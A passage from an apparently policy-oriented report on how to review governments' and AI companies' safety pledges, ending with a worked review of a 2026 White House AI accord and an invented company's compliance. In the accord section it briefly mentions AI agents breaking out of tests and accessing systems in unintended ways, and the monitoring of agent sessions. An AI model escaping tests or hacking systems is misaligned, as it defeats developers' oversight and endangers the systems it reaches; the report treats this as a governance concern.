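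The Seoul text on safety institutes was softer, because the signatories praised such institutes and said they wanted them to cooperate but did not promise to set one up. Nearly all of them did so anyway. Scholefield and colleagues list institutes or similar bodies in Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) also lists those of South Korea, Germany and Australia. Italy is the only one of the 11 signatories on neither list, though Schwab's team did not study it. Even if Italy has no institute, a reviewer could not write "not met", because Italy never promised one.

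The ministers in Seoul also wanted proposals on thresholds for severe risk ready in time for Paris. The Paris statement contained no thresholds, but the ministers had promised only proposals, and only jointly, so no single government is accountable for the omission. A better text would have named two or three governments to write a draft and set a date for publishing it.

Whether a government signs a pledge is a poor guide to its conduct. Britain declined to sign the Paris AI summit statement, saying that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. At the time, Britain ran one of the world's most active AI testing institutes, while many signatories had none. A scorecard that gave points for signing would have wrongly ranked Britain below them.

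None of the four summits set up a review of governments' earlier promises. Camelli and de Mooij (2026) explain in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that the UN dialogue is a non-negotiating forum that meets for two days a year, with no new money from the UN's regular budget. They want states to work towards a "roadmap" in the first two sessions that would include a common framework for evaluating frontier models. Its six planned outcomes do not include a review of each state's record.

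The closest thing to a promised review is the UN General Assembly's planned high-level review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that led to the dialogue. It is planned for the session that starts in September 2027. Because it covers the compact as a whole, it could find a shortfall without naming any state responsible, as the Paris Agreement's global stocktake did. A summit host could do better with little effort by listing the checkable promises from earlier summits and asking each signatory for a one-page answer on each promise.

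### From self-reporting to inspection

Ho, Barnhart and colleagues argue in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) that states may need outside monitoring where each has a reason to undercut the others' rules. For example, a government might go easy on its AI companies to help them beat foreign rivals. Ho and colleagues describe a range of monitoring options and warn that the more intrusive ones are harder to agree on.

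| Form of review | Precedent | What the reviewer examines | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reporting | Paris Agreement | The state's own account | A state can leave out its failures |
| Monitoring of jurisdictions | FATF; the UN's aviation and shipping agencies | National rules and, in some cases, their enforcement | Agreeing on standards is slow |
| Inspection | Nuclear safeguards | Large data centres | Inspectors might learn state secrets |

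Inspection is plausible for AI because training the most capable models takes a lot of computing power, which is hard to hide. But Ho and colleagues also cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model of fixed ability falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost $100,000 six years later. Inspectors would detect the training of the newest models but gradually become unable to detect developers copying older ones, which might still be dangerous.

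The history of arms control is not encouraging either. Negotiators found verification difficult for the Chemical Weapons Convention and failed to agree on it for the Biological Weapons Convention. States are also reluctant to join such treaties because they fear that others will cheat in secret.

Inspecting data centres would be excessive for the promises governments have made so far. A reviewer can check without a site visit whether an institute exists, has a budget and took part in a joint test. Inspection would start to make sense if governments promised to limit how powerful a model anyone could train.

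### Certifying states and tying trade to the result

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. It would work in four steps:

1. States agree on minimum rules. For example, each government might license models trained with more than 10²⁴ calculations, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than 1,000 specialised chips.
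2. The organisation checks whether each state has adopted the rules and can enforce them.
3. Certified states ban imports of products made with AI from uncertified states. They may also refuse to export AI chips to them.
4. States must put these trade restrictions into their own law to be certified.

The last step is optional in the proposal, but it is the cleverest part. Punishing a rule-breaker usually hurts the punisher too, so each state hopes others will do it. Under this step, the restrictions apply by default, so a government that wanted to spare an ally would have to change its own law and risk losing its own certificate.

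Civil aviation already works similarly. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well each state oversees its airlines and publishes the results. If a country's oversight falls short, the US aviation regulator can ban its airlines from flying to the United States. States also get help to improve. After a 2016 audit of Kyrgyzstan, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained officials there. Trager and colleagues also cite a 2022 study which found that treaties with trade provisions were much more likely to produce their intended effects.

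The comparison with aviation has limits because officials can stop an aircraft at the border but can't easily tell which AI model helped design an imported car or write its software. Most complex products now probably involve AI somewhere in their supply chain, so a strict ban would cover an enormous range of goods, while a loose one would be easy to evade.

The threat is also weakest against the leading AI states, where it matters most. FATF's listings work partly because banks lose little when they stop dealing with a small economy. If the United States went uncertified, other countries would have to give up American AI models and the products built with them, and few would do it. Trager and colleagues concede that if a few key markets left, others could follow, weakening or ending the arrangement. They also assumed in 2023 that the leading AI states would soon have domestic regulators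 with licensing powers, but the United States still has no such regulator.

States would also need to agree on what to regulate. The thresholds in the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ calculations, a ten-thousandfold difference. Several proposals would revise their thresholds regularly as training becomes more efficient.

*Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a short summary by Trager, Kreps and Harack, suggests that a few major players could start the regime and let others join. Such a group could begin with published audits and leave out the trade bans. That would give up most of the enforcement but show whether assessors can judge an AI regulator at all.

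### Comparing countries today

Two studies from 2026 each compare many countries. The World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based international organisation, assessed 24 countries, including the United States and China. Schwab and colleagues mapped 19 countries and territories and the EU, all of which they judged to lack a frontier developer of their own.

The World Internet Conference asked 130 yes-or-no questions about each country, using public evidence up to 31 August 2026. It grouped them under 22 indicators and graded each indicator S (the best), A, B, C or D. It did not combine the grades into country scores or rank the countries. About two-thirds of the countries got an S or an A for setting standards, which the conference calls having "relatively stable arrangements". Only about a quarter got an S or an A for reporting incidents, and about a fifth for controlling deployment.

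On the indicator for laws, a country with a binding AI rule gets a B. To get an A, it also needs a record of a regulator acting on a particular product. One meeting between a regulator and a company counts, so an A shows that a regulator has acted at least once, but not that it acts often or that anyone is safer.

Some grades also credit governments for what companies do. On the adversarial testing indicator, a country can get an A if "domestic institutions" publish two kinds of test results, and the accepted sources include companies' own system cards. In principle, a government whose companies publish a lot could get an A without doing anything. One of the 130 questions is whether the country signed joint international statements. Many of the contributors come from Chinese companies and institutions, and China is among the countries assessed, so it would be useful for another team to regrade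 a sample.

Schwab and colleagues read the laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills of 20 jurisdictions up to 30 July 2026. They recorded each provision on general-purpose AI in four areas: assessing severe risks, testing models, prohibitions and their monitoring, and reporting serious incidents. Sixteen jurisdictions had provisions in at least three areas, but only 22 per cent of the provisions were in binding law.

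Of the 136 provisions on testing identified in the paper, 90 allowed self-assessment and 30 allowed an independent third party, with some allowing either. Six were in binding law. According to the abstract, no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models, but the detailed results also count a South Korean law, so it is safer to say that at most two jurisdictions do.

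Their treatment of missing evidence is worth copying. They recorded an "absence" only after completing a fixed search, and marked a case "coverage uncertain" if they could not complete it. An outside expert also checked the findings for each jurisdiction. By contrast, the World Internet Conference recorded "No" whenever it found no evidence, while warning that the arrangement might still exist.

Schwab and colleagues say they coded what texts require, not what happens in practice. Practice can be stricter or looser than the texts suggest. A Japanese expert told them that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", so a count of binding laws understates the government's power. In Canada, an expert said the voluntary code carried little weight because the main frontier developers had not signed it.

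Neither study shows whether governments kept their pledges, since a country can have excellent laws and still break a promise to join a test. A review body could use the studies to choose its questions. It could then ask each government for a few figures that come closer to measuring effects, such as how many incident reports it received last year and how many led to a product change.

### Military and classified systems

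Both studies and the certification proposal leave out military AI. Schwab and colleagues explain that many defence rules are unpublished, so an outsider can't tell a secret rule from a missing one. Reviewers who leave out military systems should state this next to every country's result, or readers may assume a good mark covers the whole government.

Trager and colleagues count all AI as civilian except what a state builds under its direct authority for sensitive purposes. A commercial model that a defence ministry buys would therefore still fall under the rules for its developer, and a reviewer could check how the company tested it but not how the ministry used it.

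Governments could make checkable promises about their own military systems. They could promise to publish their policy, name the office that approves autonomous weapons and report how many legal reviews of new weapons they complete each year. A treaty already requires many states to carry out such reviews. The figures would show that a review procedure exists, but not that the weapons are safe.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is probably the best precedent for handling secret evidence. After the Gulf War revealed hidden nuclear sites in Iraq, the agency began to consider intelligence from member states. It limited access to a few staff under confidentiality agreements and kept its own ability to check the intelligence. An AI review body could receive classified briefings on the same terms, but should not rate a pledge as "met" on an official's assurance alone.

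### Rival powers

Peer review would be harder between the United States and China than between OECD members. The major powers share an interest in safe flights and in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, but Trager and colleagues think their interests in AI diverge more. Some governments might use a review to learn about a rival's best companies, and researchers believe something similar happened through the IAEA.

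Under one proposal, each government would inspect its own AI developers, and an international body would judge only whether the government did so properly. Keeping foreign inspectors out of the companies reduces the risk of leaks, but some risk remains because up-to-date standards may reveal how the best models work. The international body would also have to trust each government's account of its own national champions. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, made the same point about lifts, saying that a sign stating that the owner had inspected a lift would be less credible than one from an independent inspector.

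A review between rivals should start with evidence that neither side needs to hide, such as published test methods, incident procedures and attendance at joint exercises. Reviewers from third countries could write the findings. Rivals may also choose different forums. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found a World AI Cooperation Organization, and a government that dislikes the questions it faces in one forum could point to its membership of another.

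### States without a frontier developer

Most countries have no frontier AI developer for their government to inspect. For these governments, a reviewer should mark promises about licensing or testing such companies "not applicable" and concentrate on what they control: government purchasing, the use of AI in public services, incident reporting and help for other countries.

In New South Wales, government agencies must use an assessment framework that covers whether an AI system resists being shut down. Japan's purchasing guideline calls for checks before a government system goes into use and again after a major update to its model. A reviewer could ask for the completed forms.

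Schwab and colleagues discuss Anton Leicht's argument that states outside the AI frontier can't constrain the leading developers and should govern how people use the models instead. They reply that these states can close many gaps at home without waiting for an international agreement. The two positions overlap, since both leave a good deal for a national review to check.

Smaller states may also lack the staff to do the checking. Under the proposal by Trager and colleagues, the international organisation could monitor companies for any state that asked, while the state kept the power to punish them. This would spread the cost and apply similar standards everywhere. However, a state could punish a company only if it had some legal presence in the country.

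### Governments that depend on the companies they review

A government may want a developer's investment, buy its models for the civil service and need its permission to test them. Schwab and colleagues report that Britain's AI Security Institute has no statutory mandate and tests only the models that companies choose to submit. Of the 11 jurisdictions in their study with an evaluation body, only the EU has one that can act on its findings. An institute without such powers depends on companies' cooperation, which gives it a reason to be tactful in public.

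Legal powers would help, but they would not remove a government's interest in the success of its own industry. The United States faced this problem when a single agency both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress split the agency in 1974 and made a separate regulator responsible for safety. AI institutes could likewise be kept separate from the ministries responsible for attracting investment.

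A government can also make itself easier to review by promising to publish a list every six months of the models its institute asked to test, the companies that agreed and how long access took. Such a list would have settled the question about access that British officials avoided in 2024. A partner country's institute, which would have less to lose from an unwelcome result, could then repeat a sample of the tests.

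## A worked example: reviewing the White House accord of 2026

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House accord on AI on 29 September 2026, but only the companies made promises in it. The text is short and the first deadlines are weeks away, so a review body could still write its indicators before any evidence arrives.

### What the companies signed

The document, formally the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", is under 400 words long, according to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces nearly all of the text. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott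 and Hendrycks, 2026) notes that "super intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI in general.

Each company promised four "layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls that monitor models' abilities and alignment (whether they do what their developers intend) around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls should also ensure that models don't hack or access technical systems in "unintended ways".
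2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the staff running the controls and from the internal and external auditors.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards. There is no penalty for breaking any of these promises. The signatories wrote only that it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

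More than 30 people sat at the president's table, but only six companies signed. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) says that Microsoft and Amazon attended but did not sign, and relays reports that Zuckerberg wrote the draft. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) cites a source who said Zuckerberg began thinking about it at a state dinner the week before. So one of the companies under review probably wrote the standard in about a week.

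### The dates announced in December

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the six companies agreed on some with the government's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In September, Trump spoke of a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The task force may be that committee, but under the December agreement each company's own board reviews whether the company has complied.

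The table shows the five items, based on Stan's list and the White House wording in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The numbers in the last column are illustrative.

| Item | Can a reviewer find it false? | Evidence that would settle it | What is missing | Better wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026 | Only if there is no team at all | Dated appointments; organisation chart | Size, powers, separation from the staff who run the controls | "By 31 December, the company will appoint at least ten full-time staff who do not run the controls. Their head can delay a release." |
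| Hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 | Yes, if nobody signed by then | Signed contract | Scope, independence, a date for finishing | "The auditor will assess every control by 30 June 2027, and the company will publish a summary within 30 days." |
| Announce a roadmap and timeline for safety controls by 31 December 2026 | Yes, if there is no roadmap or no timeline | Saved copy of the announcement | Required contents; a duty to follow it | "The roadmap will give a date for every control. The company will give 90 days' notice before weakening or delaying one." |
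| Have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 | Partly, because "in place" could mean written or in use | Approved text; logs showing that staff follow it | A common minimum; the models covered | "The company will publish the standards, apply them to every model its staff use, and show the reviewer the logs." |
| Aim to have an independent board committee meet by 31 January 2027 | Hardly | Minutes | A firm promise; a test of independence | "A committee of directors who are not employees will meet by 31 January, and the company will publish the date and attendance." |

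The accord sets a deadline for hiring an auditor but not for finishing an audit. A company could sign a contract on 31 December, have no audit report a year later, and still have kept its promise. The promise about the board committee is even weaker. If the committee has not met by February, the company can say that it aimed to hold a meeting, and only internal records showing that nobody tried to arrange one could disprove that.

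The December wording also differs from the accord in two ways that could change a mark. In the accord, the companies promised to "partner with" an auditor or evaluator, but in December they agreed to "hire" an auditor. A company that relied only on METR, which takes no fees, would satisfy the accord but arguably not the December promise. Penalising a company for choosing an unpaid reviewer would be odd, so a review body should probably accept both paid and unpaid reviewers.

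The other difference concerns hacking. Under the accord, controls should stop models accessing systems in "unintended" ways, but the word in the December statement is "unexpected". After this year's incidents, a developer might well expect some of its agents to break out of a test, even though it doesn't intend them to. Under the December wording, it could argue that such a break-out did not count. The difference is probably a drafting slip. The accord is the text the companies signed, so the review body should use "unintended" and announce this before the first round.

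That clause on hacking is the closest the accord comes to promising a result. An intrusion after 29 September would be strong evidence that a company's controls had failed. But the company could reply that it promised only to have controls, and that no control is perfect. The review body would need to settle beforehand how to judge such a case too, perhaps by asking separately whether the controls existed and whether they worked.

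### Who reviews, and how closely

Anyone can start a review without the companies' permission. For example, a university group or a non-profit could check public pages to see whether each company has announced a roadmap, but it would need the companies' cooperation to see contracts, logs and minutes.

Each company would get two reviewers, drawn at random from a list and paid from a common fund. A third person would handle disputes. None of them should work for the company's auditor, which the company chooses and pays. The reviewers would repeat a few of that auditor's tests.

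Every finding would carry a label showing how much the reviewers verified. Some would rest only on public documents. Most of the others would be at AAL-1, the lowest of the four assurance levels, because the company would choose which records to hand over. AAL-2 by the autumn seems a reasonable goal for the findings on controls.

The form fits on two pages, so a company can't reasonably claim that it lacks the time.

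| Page and line | What the company enters |
|---|---|
| 1.1 Internal team | Head, number of staff, how many also run the controls, date of appointment |
| 1.2 External auditor | Name, date of signing, scope, other fees from the company, date for finishing, freedom to publish |
| 1.3 Roadmap | Every control, with its date and the models it covers |
| 2.1 Minimum standards | Text, approver, date of approval, any model exempted |
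| 2.2 Board committee | Members, their ties to management, date of meeting, reports received |
| 2.3 Incidents | Every case since 29 September 2026 of a model accessing a system without authorisation |
| 2.4 Changes | Anything altered since the last form, with the old text |
| 2.5 Withheld | Line, reason and expiry date |
| 2.6 Signature | Name and post of the officer who answers for the form |

Each line would also have a box for what was already in place on 29 September 2026, since Rugaber and colleagues reported that the companies were taking some of these steps or had promised them before the accord. Memories and records from September are still fresh enough to fill it in. Microsoft and Amazon should get the same form. If they make the same changes as the signatories without signing, the accord probably didn't cause those changes.

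A first-year timetable might run as follows.

| Date in 2027 | Step |
|---|---|
| 15 January | Companies return page 1 |
| 29 January | Reviewers send draft marks on page 1 |
| 12 February | Companies comment on those marks and return page 2 |
| 26 February | Review body publishes the findings on page 1 |
| 19 March | Reviewers send draft marks on page 2 |
| 2 April | Companies comment |
| 16 April | Review body publishes the findings on page 2 |
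| 16 July | Review body publishes re-checks of open findings |
| 29 September | Review body publishes the first full annual review |

Major releases, serious incidents and changes to a roadmap or standard would trigger the usual extra checks outside these dates. The review body should also act if an auditor resigns or a company replaces one. An auditor may leave over a disagreement about its findings, and the public would otherwise hear only the company's explanation.

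Several of the accord's promises, including the outside assessment, have no due date. The review body could announce in January that it will treat these as due on the accord's first anniversary. Companies may object that they never agreed to this, so the review body should state in every finding based on that date that it chose the date itself.

### Marking an invented company

Suppose a seventh company, Cedar, signed the accord on the same terms and agreed to the review. Cedar has two released models and one unreleased model that its staff use.

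Cedar returns page 1 on 14 January. Its internal team has 14 people, and an appointment memo dated 7 December shows that the team existed in time. Nine of them did the same work before the accord. The mark is "met", and the note beside it gives both numbers.

Cedar claims to have hired an accounting firm as its auditor in December, but the signature on the contract it supplies is dated 11 January, so the draft mark is "not met". Cedar responds with an engagement letter dated 21 December that fixes the fee, scope and starting date. The reviewers ask the accounting firm for its own copy, which matches, so they change the mark to "met" and record the change in the public log. If the letter had only expressed a wish to negotiate, the draft mark would have stood. The reviewers also note publicly that the contract sets no date for finishing the work.

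Cedar announced its roadmap on 30 December, a day before the deadline. The roadmap lists nine controls but gives dates for only seven. The reviewers therefore split the item into two indicators and mark the announcement "met" and the timeline "not met".

On 12 February, Cedar returns page 2 with its minimum standards, which its chief executive approved on 28 January, so that indicator is "met". The standards require staff to read one in 500 sessions in which an AI agent works alone. The accord sets no common minimum, so one in 5,000 would also have passed. The reviewers comment on this in a separate note on how demanding the standards are.

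The reviewers then ask for logs showing that staff follow the standards. Cedar provides them for its two released models but refuses for the unreleased one, citing security. The reviewers mark this "not shown" and note that the company refused.

The board committee met on 4 February. Since Cedar had only aimed to hold the meeting by 31 January, the reviewers publish the date without a mark.

The reviewers also check individual claims. Cedar's form and roadmap contain 30 that can be checked. The reviewers check all six that concern severe risks, and after Cedar's officer signs the form, they randomly pick eight of the other 24 to check. If three of those 24 were false, the sample would have a 72 per cent chance of including at least one of them.

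One of the eight is false. Cedar wrote that its automatic monitor had covered every agent session in the first week of February, but the logs show that it covered 47,800 of 51,000, or about 94 per cent. The reviewers therefore check the remaining 16 claims and find another false one. Cedar wrote that all 14 team members had finished their security training, but only 11 had. In all, the reviewers confirm 27 claims, find two false and can't verify one, which concerns the unreleased model.

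Each claim takes half a day to check, so the 30 checks take 15 working days. A clean sample would have taken seven. Even six companies with Cedar's problems would take 90 working days, well under half a year's work for one person.

The two false claims do not themselves break the accord, because no signatory promised to report accurately. The reviewers publish corrections to them. If Cedar had made the same claims in its public safety documents, it might also be liable for them under California law.

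By 16 April, the public table looks like this.

| Indicator | Mark | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Team formed by 31 December | Met | AAL-1 |
| Auditor hired by 31 December | Met (draft: not met) | AAL-1 |
| Roadmap announced by 31 December | Met | Public documents |
| Roadmap has a timeline | Not met | Public documents |
| Minimum standards approved by 31 January | Met | AAL-1 |
| Standards in use on every model | Not shown (refused) | AAL-1 |
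| Board committee met by 31 January | Not scored: an aim only | – |
| Outside assessment finished | Due 29 September, a date the review body chose | – |

The table is more informative than a single figure. A journalist who wanted one could report that Cedar met four of its six scored indicators, or 67 per cent. Cedar's press office would leave out the indicator marked "not shown" and report four out of five, or 80 per cent.

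### A changed commitment and a late answer

Cedar adds the two missing dates on 1 March, three days after the reviewers publish their findings on the roadmap and within the 30 days allowed for repairing a document. A reviewer who did not write the finding checks the new text and changes the status to "fixed and checked". The original "not met" stays on the record.

But the same edit also moves the date by which Cedar promised to extend its automatic monitor to unreleased models, from 31 March to 30 September. Cedar explains that the monitor was slowing down its researchers. The reviewers compare the versions, put both in the register and label the change "weaker".

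They can't mark Cedar "not met" on 31 March, because by then the promise has a later deadline and the accord does not restrict such changes. Under the 90-day notice rule in the table of better wordings, the old deadline would have applied until 30 May, and a missing monitor on 31 March would have been a breach.

Cedar has now delayed monitoring for the same model whose logs it withheld, so readers may suspect that there were no logs to show. The reviewers can report the two facts together, but the mark remains "not shown" because a suspicion isn't evidence.

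In June, after a large customer asks about the open item, Cedar lets a reviewer read the logs at its offices. The earliest entry is from 8 March, so staff were not following the standards for that model on 31 January. In July, the mark changes to "not met", with the status "fixed and checked".

This exposes a weakness in the three marks, because Cedar's record would have looked better if it had kept refusing. The review body can reduce the temptation to refuse by listing refusals separately and writing to the board about any still open after 90 days. A separate promise to show the evidence would remove that temptation.

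The auditor signs its first assessment on 3 September. It covers six of Cedar's nine controls. The reviewers don't need a "partly met" mark because they use separate indicators for whether the assessment is finished and whether it covers every control. They mark the first "met" and the second "not met".

### The case for the accord as it stands

Zuckerberg made the main argument for the accord when he presented it. He said it aimed to give customers and the public confidence through several layers of auditing, and he called it "a start" that the whole industry could agree on, as The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'* (2026) reported. Competitors who disagree about the size of the risk signed the same document, and nine weeks later they had deadlines.

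Congress had nothing comparable at the time. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the accord as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump opposed. House Speaker Mike Johnson called consensus there "elusive" and said that technology had overtaken the principles in an earlier House report. Robles's (2026) *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* reported that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

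Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" and sees it as a path towards a standard for self-regulation, but says some questions remain open (Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*). Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the accord balances regulation with room for innovation, including in safety.

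The accord could also become a basis for law. The French lawyer Eric Barbry told AFP that companies can't simply ignore such voluntary codes, especially when calls for regulation are growing. Legislators could adopt the four layers almost unchanged, but they would have to add definitions, deadlines and penalties. A year of completed forms would help them by showing which requirements companies can meet and where companies disagree about the wording.

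The companies left out the parts that take longest to negotiate, such as what counts as a frontier model and how good the controls have to be, so their speed is less impressive than it looks. Still, a reviewer can check the deadlines for the auditor and the roadmap, which makes this short text more useful to a reviewer than a long one without dates.

### The case against

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight (Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*). The December dates support this objection, since each company writes its own minimum standards, chooses its own auditor and reports to its own board. Six companies could all be marked "met" on 31 January while providing very different levels of protection.

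In *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, Görgen (2026) adds that no public authority receives the reports or can impose sanctions. Barbry also asked who would punish a company that broke the principles, and noted that an audit does not stop incidents. Duball reported that when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse, he named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA but not the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive claims by companies.

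Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told reporters that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. If he is right, even an excellent stocktake of the accord would achieve little, because developers would still be under pressure to release models quickly. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that the public should trust self-policing so much, since hacking incidents will have greater consequences as models improve.

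On 21 September, eight days before the signing, a group of more than 20 countries, including Germany and Canada, asked for compulsory tests and outside reviews of the leading models, New Vision reported. The United States, Britain, China, France and Russia did not join.

Wheeler's objection seems the strongest of these, because it applies even if every company acts in good faith. Publishing the standards side by side and reporting how demanding each one is can answer part of it without a law. The missing penalty is harder to fix. Even Amodei, who signed, said that the mechanism for addressing the risks was "still under discussion", and Musk described the arrangement as "grading each other's homework". The text provides for outside auditors, so Musk's description fits only if they turn out to be too close to the companies.

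### What to look for in January and February 2027

In the first week of January, anyone can check whether each company has announced a roadmap, and should save a dated copy. The most useful details are whether every control has a date and whether the controls cover models that only the company's staff use. The companies did not promise to name their auditors, so a company that hasn't named one by then may still have hired one. Reviewers should ask, and mark the item "not shown" if the company doesn't answer.

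If a company does name its auditor, readers should look for the scope of the work, the completion date and any other business between the company and the auditor. An accounting firm can check who approved a release but may know little about whether a test for biological dangers is any good, so a company might need more than one reviewer. Anthropic already works with METR, SecureBio and Accenture, and may present those arrangements as its answer to the accord. That would keep the promise but add little to what the company already does.

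The standards due on 31 January may stay private, because the companies promised only to have them "in place". If several companies publish theirs, it will be worth comparing them quickly. Nearly identical texts would suggest that the companies had agreed on a common minimum at their regular meetings, and it would then matter how low they had set it. Very different texts would support Wheeler.

In early February, a company whose board committee has met will probably announce it, since doing so is easy. Readers should check who sits on the committee, because even directors who are not employees may depend on a founder who controls most of the votes. SpaceX deserves particular attention because Musk signed for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, the White House named SpaceX in December, and the accord does not specify which board is responsible.

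The government's conduct also matters. The task force knows which companies agreed to what and could publish a one-page list of who met the deadlines. If it has published nothing by the end of February, outsiders will have to rely on press reports. A new hacking incident would be the hardest early test of the accord. Outsiders could then see whether the company's new team found it, whether the auditor and the board heard about it, and how long the public waited to learn of it.
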